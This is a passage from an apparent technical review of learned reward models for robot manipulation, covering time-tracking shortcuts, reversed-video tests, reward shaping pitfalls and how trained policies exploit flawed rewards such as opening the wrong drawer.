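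This pattern doesn't look like time-tracking, because models that tracked only elapsed time should have done no better than guessing on pick-and-place as well, unless the length of an execution happened to reveal its quality. The decline suggests that the models detect obvious failures, like a missed grasp, but not poor execution in harder tasks. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failed and careless behaviour in the training data, and found that adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt improved its agreement with people. Part of the decline may also come from disagreement among people, who probably differ more about how well a robot wiped a whiteboard than about whether it picked up a cup. The agreement figures don't separate this disagreement from the models' errors.

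The way Tian and colleagues turned a curve into a single number may matter as well. They added up the scores of all the steps. For a pure time predictor, the sum is

1/T + 2/T + … + T/T = (T + 1)/2

which makes a 200-frame execution worth 100.5 and a 100-frame execution worth 50.5, whatever happens in them. Even a perfect progress score can go wrong here. Suppose one robot shelves the cup smoothly in 100 frames, which adds up to 50.5. Another reaches a progress of 0.6 in 20 frames and then holds the cup in the air for the remaining 80. Its sum is 54.3, so the failure wins although the two videos are equally long. If it hesitates for 180 frames instead of 80, its sum is 114.3.

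Lengths do vary in RoboArena. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who used it as training data, report that its executions stop at highly varied moments. The summing might also help explain why ReWiND did better in this evaluation than in the Robometer comparison, where only the final score counted. ReWiND agreed with people on at least 72% of pick-and-place pairs here, which corresponds to a tau of at least 0.44, but its tau in the Robometer comparison was 0.01. The two groups trained ReWiND on different data and tested it on different robots, so the summing is only one possible explanation. Tian and colleagues did not report rankings based on final scores, which would have made their results easier to interpret.

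They give two examples of scores that rise while the robot fails its task. In the first, which they filmed on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. The second is the earlier video of nuts landing beside the plate.

Neither example shows whether the models track elapsed time. The lid did get closer to the table during the collision, so a score for that part of the task should have risen, but the models did not account for the condition about the bowl. In the pouring task, some nuts may have reached the plate while others missed it. Progress would then have risen too under some scoring conventions, though not to the level of a clean pour. The models subtract nothing for damage or mess. A policy could exploit that fault, but a model that did not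 use elapsed time at all could also have it.

A more recent test using RoboArena is less demanding. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures recall, the share of human-selected successful executions that a model also classifies as successful. Recall was 96.7% for the paper's own model, NimCritic, and 90.7% for Robo-Dopamine. But recall does not take false alarms into account. Only 1,220 of the 10,750 executions were human-selected successes, and a pure time predictor, which treats the end of every video as completion, would have had a recall of 100%.

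### Playing a video backwards

Playing a successful video in reverse tests a reward without requiring any failed executions. In the reversed cup video, the hand takes the cup off the shelf, carries it down and leaves it on the table. If the score depends on the state of the task, each frame should score the same as before, so the score should fall from 1 towards 0 as the reversed video plays, whereas a frame counter's score rises again.

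Researchers compare the two directions by putting the scores for the reversed video back into the original frame order and computing the correlation again. A model that follows the task gets a value near 1 both times, while a pure time predictor gets 1 for the original and −1 for the reversed video. Liu, Du and colleagues use a variant, Cycle-VOC, in which the video runs forwards and then backwards without a break. They average the correlation with rising progress in the first half and the correlation with falling progress in the second, so a pure time predictor gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

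The cup video shows that the two versions detect different shortcuts. The table gives the result for a smooth success and four things a score might track.

| What the score follows | Original video | Reversed video | Forwards, then backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of frames so far | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Visual change since the first frame | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The position of the hand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
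| Task progress | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score that measures visual change from the first frame fails on the reversed video because it rises as the scene moves further from the finished state. It passes the forwards-and-backwards test because that video returns to its first frame. A score that follows the hand passes both tests, since the hand and the cup move away from the shelf together. Reversed videos can therefore reveal that a score only counts frames, but not that it rewards an empty hand over the shelf.

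*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a report on a VLM for robots, gives an early example of models doing much better on original videos than on reversed ones. On one set of videos, GPT-5.2 scored 91.45 out of 100 for the original direction and 15.29 for the reversed one. On videos of people handling objects, Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.48 forward and 50.15 reversed. A positive result on reversed videos means that the scores the model gave still fell somewhat as the videos ran backwards, so these models were using the images, but much less reliably than the forward results suggest.

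### Forward and reverse results on long tasks

LOOM, Xu and colleagues' benchmark for longer tasks, has 300 videos that include hesitations, setbacks and recoveries. They measured how well each model's scores correlated with a reference curve instead of the frame order. To build the curve, a VLM and human reviewers divided every video into actions. Each useful action receives a fixed credit, a failed attempt temporarily receives half that credit, and an action that undoes earlier work cancels the credit for that work. Correctly predicting a setback therefore raises a model's correlation.

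The table shows rank correlations for single-task videos and for videos with several tasks in a row, which last 51 seconds on average.

| Model | One task, forward | One task, reversed | Several tasks, forward | Several tasks, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-CUT | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| VLAC, larger version | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Robometer | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| RynnValue | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
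| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| NimCritic, whole video at once | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| NimCritic, video split into tasks | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

VLAC-CUT's result on the longer videos is strong evidence of time-tracking in a trained reward model. It had the best forward correlation of the eight specialised models from other groups, but its scores also rose when the same videos ran backwards. It could have been measuring change since the first frame instead of counting frames, but either way its score depended more on how long the video had been playing than on what the robot had achieved. On single tasks its reverse correlation was positive, meaning its scores tended to fall when the videos ran backwards, so the model seems to rely on the shortcut when it fails to track progress through a long sequence.

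The results for Robometer and the larger VLAC are less clear. Their reverse correlations on the longer videos are close to zero, which could mean that they partly follow the task and partly raise the score with time. Both tendencies would raise the score in a forward video but cancel out in a reversed one. Random scores would also give correlations near zero in reverse, but they would not give the forward correlations of 0.52 and 0.60.

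RynnValue and Robo-Dopamine instead do better on reversed videos, which time-tracking can't explain. Their scores may drift downwards as a long video continues, which would lower their correlation with progress on forward videos and raise it on reversed ones. Whatever the cause, RynnValue scores these longer videos poorly when it has to score them whole, with a forward correlation of 0.10.

GVL is missing from the table because comparing forward and reversed videos is uninformative for it. Xu and colleagues had it score each video's shuffled frames once and used the same scores for both directions, so its two correlations are necessarily equal. For example, both are 0.74 with Gemini 3.8 Flash on the longer videos. Any model that looks at one frame at a time will also have equal correlations in both directions, even if it has learned only where the arm usually ends up.

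NimCritic's correlation of 0.95 in both directions depends partly on splitting long videos into tasks. A VLM makes the split before NimCritic scores the video, and the program then adds up the results in order, weighting each task by its duration. This places later tasks higher on the curve almost regardless of how well the model judges each one. The same splitting raised VLAC-CUT's reverse correlation from −0.65 to 0.37 and Robometer's from −0.01 to 0.70. Without it, NimCritic's correlations were 0.61 and 0.49. Xu and colleagues also trained NimCritic on labels made by the same credit rules that define the benchmark's reference curves. The other models were not trained on such labels.

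In one experiment, testing NimCritic only on videos in their normal order would have missed an improvement. The experiment compared a version trained on top of a frozen video network with one that also learned to predict the coming frames. On a second benchmark, both versions had a forward correlation of 0.68, but the reverse correlation was 0.24 for the first and 0.53 for the second.

### Which videos make sense backwards

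Ma and colleagues point out that many reversed videos are physically plausible. For example, a video of a drawer being opened shows it closing when reversed. If the instruction is to open the drawer, the reversed video shows a realistic way to undo the task, so the score should fall.

Pouring nuts is different because the reversed video shows nuts flying from a plate back into a cup, which is physically impossible. A model might lower its score on such a video because it detects that the finished state is disappearing, or because the footage looks strange. The correlation is the same in both cases. Liu, Du and colleagues accept this and treat reversed playback as a controlled test of the model's visual perception, even if a robot couldn't perform the reversed motion. Wang and colleagues are more doubtful about training on reversed clips, since these can show physically impossible events.

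For some tasks, a falling score would also be wrong when the video is reversed. A video of a finger pressing a button and withdrawing looks almost the same in both directions, so the reversed version still shows a successful press. The same is true of stirring a pot once with a spoon. A model that correctly raises its score during these reversed videos gets a negative correlation and looks as if it only counts frames.

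Even a plausible reversed video doesn't look much like a typical failure. In a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup, the hand holds the cup until it reaches the table, whereas in a real drop the cup falls within a few frames and the hand keeps moving without it. A good result on the reversed video is therefore weak evidence that the reward will handle the drop correctly.

### Stalled executions

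Rank correlation is poor at detecting a score that keeps rising after the robot has stalled. Suppose a robot brings the cup halfway to the shelf in five frames and then does nothing for another five. True progress rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there. The rank correlation between this curve and a pure time predictor is 0.89, because the predictor matches the first half and the tied values in the second half lower the correlation only a little. So a model can do well on a benchmark with a correct reference curve and still reward a robot for standing still. Comparing the final scores reveals the error, because true progress ends at 0.5 and the predictor ends at 1.

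Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested a failure detector on successes and 70 failures. About half of the failures were drops, spills and other irreversible events, and in the other half the robot stalled, moved back and forth or stopped too early. The detector computes the correlation between Robometer's scores and time over a short sliding window and raises an alarm when it becomes clearly negative, below −0.5 in their published examples. With a pure time predictor, this correlation is always 1, so the detector would never raise an alarm. With Robometer, the detector caught 77% of the failures on average over seven tasks and raised no alarm on 70% of the successes.

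These averages don't separate stalls from drops. The ideal response to a stall is a level score, which has no negative correlation with time, so this rule would miss the stall unless the score also dipped. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues plot two examples of stalled executions. Robometer's score levels off in one and swings up and down in the other while the robot keeps moving. A frame counter would rise steadily in both, but two chosen examples can't show how often Robometer responds this way.

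## What a policy learns from such a reward

Testing a reward model on recorded videos shows how it scores existing behaviour. Training then changes the policy's behaviour in whatever way raises the score, so an error that affects few recordings can come to affect most of the robot's attempts. The harm depends partly on the error and partly on how the training program turns scores into rewards.

### A reward that only measures time

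If each step's reward is the change in a score of t/T, every action earns the same reward, as in the ten-frame example. With a time limit of T = 100 steps and no discounting, an arm that shelves the cup on the last step and an arm that waves in the air for 100 steps both collect a total reward of 1. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it leads to a better return than usual, and here no action does, so the policy learns nothing. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the later rewards equally in every execution.

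Once executions can end early, the returns differ, but failure earns more. If success ends the execution, an arm that shelves the cup in 20 steps collects 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, while an arm that never succeeds collects 1. A program could instead wait until each execution ends and divide by its actual length. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 20-step execution is then worth 0.91 and a 100-step execution 0.63, so the robot gains by ending the execution quickly in any way, even by knocking the cup off the table if that stops the execution.

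A reward that measures only time is easy to recognise as useless, because the success rate doesn't rise. When a score follows the usual motion, its flaw is harder to notice, because the policy learns something from it. HOLD reports that a simulated arm trained without a success reward learned to match its position in the goal image and ignored the puck. In the LIV planning study, R3M's score favoured any action that visibly changed the scene.

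### Waiting at a high score

Some programs reward the robot at every step with the score itself instead of the change in score. Suppose a hand holding the cup just short of the shelf scores 0.9, and shelving the cup scores 1 and ends the execution. Waiting for 20 steps earns 20 × 0.9 = 18, while finishing immediately earns 1. Without a time limit and with γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the reward for finishing would have to exceed 90. All the scores in this example are correct, but the robot hovers near the goal because of how the program adds them up.

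*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on scores summed in this way for two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The scores came from Robo-Dopamine and were shifted and rescaled by fixed amounts, so the robot received positive reward for every step it stayed in a state with an above-average score. After 300,000 steps of practice, the policies solved neither task. On the microwave task, the fifth of policy checkpoints with the highest model reward had a true success rate of 0.5%.

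Dream2Reward, the paper's own reward, learns from successful videos to predict how the picture should change over the next half second, then compares that prediction with the actual change. A stalled robot gets a low reward because the picture hardly changes. Policies trained on Dream2Reward succeeded nearly every time on both tasks, so successful videos alone were enough to learn a working reward for these two tasks. The results are less informative about Robo-Dopamine, because its developers recommend using its score differently from how the paper used it.

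Paying only for changes in the score removes the direct payment for waiting. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that this still encourages a robot to stay in states with high scores. If the reward is Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is the score, the discounted return over an endless execution is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

which is again a discounted sum of scores. But if finishing were certain and the cup kept its score of 1 afterwards, finishing would still beat waiting at 0.9. The problem arises when finishing is risky. Suppose the last movement succeeds half the time and otherwise returns the cup to a score of 0.2, with no time for another try. The expected change is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.3, so holding still is better. With a true reward of 1 for success, the expected gain becomes 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.2, and the robot should try.

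Tan and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping plus a reward of 1 for completion. On three real tasks, success averaged 85.0% with this design and 41.3% without the shaping method. Without shaping, the robots reached states that were nearly good enough and stayed there. This fits the calculation above, but the plain change in score lacks both the completion reward and the discount factor, and the experiment didn't test their effects separately.

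The discount factor does discourage waiting. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The second part is a penalty for being in a state with a high score. With γ = 0.99, waiting for 20 steps at a score of 0.9 reduces the total reward by 0.18, whereas adding up the scores would increase it by 18.

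### When the shaping theorem protects the policy

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however wrong the score used as the potential is, even if it only tracks elapsed time. But their proof assumes conditions that robot training often doesn't meet.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential has to be zero in the final state because no later step subtracts it. Programs often stop an episode at a time limit, wherever the robot is, so the final potential may not be zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this can change the best policy.

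Suppose the limit is 100 steps, γ is 0.99, and an empty hand over the shelf wrongly scores 0.9. A robot that ends there keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.9 = 0.33. A robot that shelves the cup on the last step gets 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.37 from the true reward. If shelving the cup works only 80% of the time and otherwise ends with a score of zero, it averages 0.30, less than the empty hand's 0.33. Setting the final potential to zero removes the 0.33. It also gives every failed execution from the same starting state the same total return, whether the robot nearly succeeded or stood still.

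The theorem also requires a true reward. Without one, every policy has the same total return, −Φ(s₀). A learned score can therefore teach the robot a task by itself only if training breaks the theorem's conditions, for example by letting the robot keep its final score. The theorem then no longer guarantees that errors in the score leave the best policy unchanged.

A learned success signal can hide this problem. To avoid human monitoring, Tan and colleagues count a task as complete once Robo-Dopamine's progress estimate reaches 0.95. The theorem then guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for that signal. Suppose an empty hand over the shelf gets 0.96, and the robot can reach that position in 10 steps but needs 20 to bring the cup. The empty hand earns 0.99⁹ = 0.91 and the cup earns 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83, so shaping preserves the preference for arriving without the cup.

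Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard that compares a progress estimate based on the starting image with one based on the goal image. When the two disagree, it holds the score close to its previous value. This should help in unfamiliar scenes where the estimates diverge. It may not help with an empty hand over the shelf, which looks both far from the start and close to the goal, so the two estimates could agree.

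Other methods keep a separate success signal. In RynnValue's robot trials, people labelled the successes. Nie and colleagues add their learned progress to the environment's reward and set the potential to zero in terminal states. Their policies did better than policies trained on the success-only reward. In VLAC, by contrast, the model's own output determined when a task was done.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't cover what the robot learns during training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example from a navigation task in which the potential is minus the distance to the goal and stepping into lava ends the execution. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero. A step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Over a whole execution, the shaping rewards add up to the same total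 whether the robot steps into lava or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. A robot that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of that reward.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what policies did as their learned reward rose. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward model never received.

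The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of executions, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues then trained it on 5,040 executions. The reward was Robometer's estimate, at the last frame, of the probability that the robot had succeeded. For comparison, they ran the same training with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

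Over five training runs, Robometer's reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs and in three further runs. The simulator's signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. RoboReward's larger version raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

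Judged by success rate alone, the policy improved. The reward also did well on the usual accuracy check. On the initial policy's executions, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time (an AUROC of 0.850, where guessing gives 0.5). But when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was just 0.539.

The overall AUROC was high because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 352 didn't involve the wrong drawer, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. For the 72 wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.539. Weighting the two figures by the number of failures gives (72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914)/424 = 0.850. An aggregate score can therefore be good even if the model barely distinguishes the right drawer from the wrong one.

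Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to test how the text affected Robometer's scores. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer still averaged higher (0.747) than those that opened the top one (0.602). The scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named.

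This study shows a reward for motion that looks like progress but acts on the wrong object. The case is similar to the empty hand over the shelf, where the movement also resembles a success but the required result is missing. The study does not show frame counting. Every execution lasted 300 steps, and Robometer always received eight frames from it, so a reward based only on elapsed time would have given every execution the same score.

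### How a failure can grow together with success

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training seeks a high reward r but also charges the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour, with β setting the size of the charge. The best policy then produces each execution with a probability proportional to

(its initial probability) × e^(r/β)

Suppose 100 executions of the initial policy produce 20 successes, 10 wrong-drawer failures and 70 other failures. With the scores below and β = 0.5, the shares change as follows.

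| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Weight e^(r/0.5) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 40.6% |
| Wrong drawer | 10% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 16.6% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 42.8% |

The wrong-drawer failures score lower than the successes, but they still become more common because they score far above the average of 0.27. When the penalty for changing the policy is large enough that the policy changes little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is higher than that of the executions it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other execution. Robometer's mean score for the initial policy was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so by this rule, both outcomes should become more common.

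Direct comparisons of executions before and after training support this account. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on another drawer layout, with a starting policy already trained on learned rewards. Across the five Robometer runs in this repeat, 302 executions that had initially failed in ways other than wrong-object failure became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

The rule also applies to the two errors from the start of this section. A reward that tracks only elapsed time gives executions of equal length the same score, so none scores above average and none becomes more common. A reward that tracks the hand's motion gives a score of 1 to both a smooth success and a smooth motion without the cup. If most of the initial policy's failures are stalls near the table, both of these outcomes become more common, and the success rate rises even though the reward doesn't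 distinguish success from moving without the cup.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the gain in success, because the highest scores then matter more than the averages. In a smaller version of the experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy, which generated its movements from random numbers, and trained only the choice among 24 fixed sets of those numbers. In one run with the learned reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 executions and successes fell from 12 to 4. The same training with the simulator's signal gave 54 successes and one wrong-object failure.

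### Predicting the effect before training

A second task tested the rule in advance. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy was the alternative to stacking the target. The score for stacking the target therefore had to be compared with the score for stacking the decoy, not with the overall average.

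This changes the prediction for the example with 100 executions. If wrong-object failures score 0.6 and can replace only successes scoring 0.7, the failures' share of the two outcomes falls from 33% to 29%. If the failures score 0.8 instead, their share rises to 38%.

Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that a decoy of almost the same red would be a problem only in that position. With the decoy there, stacks made with it scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.55 for correct stacks. Training on Robometer raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true signal eliminated them.

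With the two cubes swapped, training on Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88%. A third arrangement mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one. Wrong-object stacks were again predicted not to increase, and they disappeared.

The prediction requires only one set of executions from the initial policy, between 120 and 512 in these experiments, with the wrong-object failures labelled. It was right in all nine main experiments, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. But someone has to think of the relevant failure first, because a check for wrong drawers would not reveal that the reward also favours an empty hand.

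### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without retraining Robometer. After each execution, their program restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, and rendered the frames again. In the new images, an execution that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have opened nothing. When Robometer scored these images, the mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

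They also ran the policies trained in simulation on a real robot arm, without further training. The table gives the results as percentages. Each robot figure comes from 120 trials.

| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Simulator's signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
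| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer, re-rendered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

On the robot, training with Robometer led to nearly three times as many wrong-object failures as training on the simulator's signal. The difference was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly clear that Robometer increased these failures, though the size of the increase is uncertain. With re-rendered images, the policies did about as well as those trained on the simulator's signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, re-rendering eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

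Rendering the images again without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, reduced the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 in 512 executions. Of the initial 88 successes, 85 had also moved another drawer that far and would have earned no reward under this rule.

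Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore the scene, and it removes only the reward a robot gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. If the instruction names a cup, and the robot drops it and moves its empty hand to the shelf, re-rendering leaves the cup where it fell. The images don't change, so the mistaken reward remains.

### False success signals during practice

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer's and RoboReward's rewards on a real robot that had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack on a cluttered table and put it down. Practice on Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while practice on RoboReward's raised it to 55%.

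At each step, the robot's reward was −1 plus the model's progress estimate, a number from 0 to 1. When the model detected success, the −1 became 0 and the attempt ended. Success counted as detected when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6 or when RoboReward's grade was 5 out of 5. Attempts without a detected success ended after 240 steps.

This design discourages hovering, because waiting for 20 steps at a progress estimate of 0.9 now gives a total reward of −2 instead of 18. But it also rewards the robot for ending the attempt early. If the progress estimate is always 0.5 and there is no discounting, an attempt that runs to the time limit gets −120, and one that truly succeeds at step 120 gets −59. If the detector wrongly reports success at step 60, the attempt gets −29, so the robot can get more reward by triggering the detector early than by completing the task later.

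During practice, RoboReward gave 45 false success signals and 6 true ones, whereas Robometer gave 18 true ones and no false ones. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot handled something other than the bowl, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. The policy trained with it still improved from 20% to 55% success, so the fault in the reward again did not show in the success rate.

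In a two-stage task, false signals could also let the robot move on too early. It had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on, and the reward model's output determined when it could start on the lid. RoboReward often signaled success when the corn had only landed near the pot. The policy trained with RoboReward stayed at its initial success rate of 20% and often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack, while the policy trained with Robometer reached 70%.

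Robometer was accurate with the bowl but not with the drawers. Luo and colleagues applied its 0.6 threshold to 4,464 drawer executions from their smaller experiments. It classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of true successes. The false detections also came earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the true ones. When they trained the full policy with this reward, success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1.

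The difference probably arises because a bowl looks unlike the other things on the table, while the drawers differ mainly in position. In another test by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, Robometer corrected wrong-object mistakes. A robot had to put an ice cream cone on a pink plate among plates of other colours, and it usually chose the wrong plate. When Robometer selected the best of six predicted videos before each movement, success rose from 20% to 70% in ten trials. Colour identified the right plate, and Robometer only had to choose among a few candidates rather than score a policy that kept adapting to its scoring errors.

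## Ranking frames, executions and events

People who can't say whether a robot has done 40% or 60% of a task can often say which of two moments, or which of two attempts, was better. Several reward models therefore learn partly or wholly from comparisons. What they can learn depends on what is being compared. Within one successful video, the later frame always counts as better, so a model can rank every pair of frames correctly by tracking elapsed time alone. Elapsed time doesn't necessarily predict which of two whole attempts is better, and it gives the wrong ranking for the moments just before and just after a cup falls.

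### Frames from one successful video

Yang and colleagues train Rank2Reward on pairs of frames from the same demonstration. A network gives each image s a number u(s). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into the probability that frame i is better than frame j:

P(i better than j) = e^u(s_i) / (e^u(s_i) + e^u(s_j))

Nobody has to judge the frames, because the later one counts as better. For a pair in which i comes after j, the loss is

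L = −log P(i better than j) = log(1 + e^(u(s_j) − u(s_i)))

Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3 for the later frame gives 0.05.

Labeling later frames as better still labels them by time, but keeps only their order. A predictor that outputs u = ct, where t is elapsed time, ranks every pair as labeled, and its loss approaches zero as the constant c grows. A reward that tracks true progress does worse whenever a demonstration contains a setback. In the earlier ten-frame video, where the cup slips after frame 4 and the robot picks it up again, true progress contradicts the labels on 6 of the 45 pairs.

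Ranking drops the scale of the time labels, which removes one distortion. The lifted cup had the time label 0.6 in the quick demonstrator's video and 0.8 in the hesitant demonstrator's. Ranking only requires the lifted cup to score higher than the gripped cup, and that order is correct in both videos.

For the reward, Yang and colleagues set the score of the starting state to zero and convert every other score into the probability of being further along than the start:

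p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(s)))

The robot receives log p(s) at each step. This is −0.69 at the start and −0.11 at p = 0.9, so the robot gets a small penalty for each step it hovers just short of the shelf, whereas the summed scores described earlier rewarded it for hovering.

### A classifier that keeps the policy near the videos

Rank2Reward's network takes single images as input, so it can't count frames, but it can still give a high score to a state that no demonstration showed. Yang and colleagues show this in a simulated maze where the state is just a position. After training on 20 demonstrations from the top left to the bottom right, the ranking function gave high values to regions that no demonstrator had entered, so always moving towards a higher value did not necessarily lead to the goal. The maze uses no images, so similar-looking images can't explain the problem, which came from a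 lack of data in those regions.

Their remedy is a second network, D, which estimates the probability that a state comes from a demonstration and not from the policy's own practice. The reward becomes

r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

The ratio D/(1 − D) estimates how much more often the demonstrators visit a state than the policy does. Adding its logarithm, scaled by α, to the reward penalises the policy for straying from the demonstrations. Suppose α = 1. An empty hand over the shelf with p = 0.95 and D = 0.1 gets a reward of −0.05 − 2.20 = −2.25. A hand still carrying the cup, with p = 0.7 and D = 0.5, gets −0.36.

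The classifier keeps training while the robot practises. If the policy starts to exploit the empty hand, the classifier receives many images of it, which differ from the demonstrations mainly because the cup is missing. In the maze, the combined reward ended up high along the demonstrated routes and low elsewhere.

Rank2Reward learns from failures without labels, but it also treats the policy's successes as non-expert data. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the classifier D can no longer distinguish its data from theirs and returns 0.5, which makes the penalty zero. Yang and colleagues note that every task needs its own reward, background changes can cause classifier errors, and training a policy and a classifier against each other is hard to keep stable.

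The Rank2Reward paper tests its method on a real robot arm against GAIL, an older method that uses a similar classifier without the ranking. Both learned to reach a point and to push an object, and Rank2Reward finished closer to the goal. GAIL failed to learn to draw, open a drawer or push an object around an obstacle, while Rank2Reward learned each of these in under two hours of practice. In a sweeping task, GAIL left 60% of the objects on the table and Rank2Reward left none. Frame order evidently gives useful guidance when a classifier keeps the policy near the demonstrations. Because both methods use a classifier, the robot results don't show how much the classifier contributes.

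In simulation, Rank2Reward was clearly the best method on four of eight MetaWorld tasks. It did worse on pushing and door opening than ROT, which rewards a policy for matching the demonstrated images.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version on 20,000 Ego4D clips, using the last frame of each clip as the goal. On four random test clips, the reward rose when the goal was the clip's own last frame but did not rise consistently when the goal was a frame from another clip. This is weak evidence that the reward follows progress, because they had trained this version's classifier to detect whether a frame and a goal came from the same clip.

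### Comparing whole videos

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, combine frame order with comparisons between videos. Their network gives a score S(v₁:t, c) to the first t frames of a video v and a caption c. One term in the loss penalises every fall in the score during a successful video:

α Σ max(0, S(v₁:t, c) − S(v₁:t+1, c))

A pure time predictor and a constant score both get zero loss on this term. The network also receives the frames in order, so it could count them.

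The other term, like CLIP's training, rewards matching each caption to its own video over the others in the batch, and each video to its own caption. A pure time predictor gives equally long videos the same score whatever the caption, so its loss on a batch of N such videos stays at log N, the same as guessing. A network that recognises objects can do much better without detecting success, because a video of a cup and a shelf matches "put the cup on the shelf" even if the cup falls.

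Alakuijala and colleagues therefore suggest adding failed attempts filmed in similar scenes. These videos have no captions and serve only as mismatched examples for other videos' captions. The frame-order term excludes them, so the model learns that a failed video matches the caption poorly, but not at which frame the attempt went wrong.

The model's training data contained 2,000 successes and 1,600 failures from 50 MetaWorld tasks. The failures came from replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. Adding the learned score to the success-only reward raised average success on 25 tasks from 58% to 78%, measured after as much practice as a hand-written reward needed to solve each task. A version trained on Open X-Embodiment reached 63%. That collection has few failures, and its robots and scenes look unlike the simulator, so either or both could explain the lower figure.

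On four harder tasks not in the reward model's training data, the success rate was 79% with the learned score, 63% with LIV (the next best), and 42% with the success reward alone. As in the tests of TimeRewarder, the true success signal was present throughout, so the learned score never had to replace it.

### Robometer's three losses

Robometer, from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, compares executions more directly. Its input during training is an instruction and two videos, and its loss has three parts:

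L = L_prog + L_succ + L_pref

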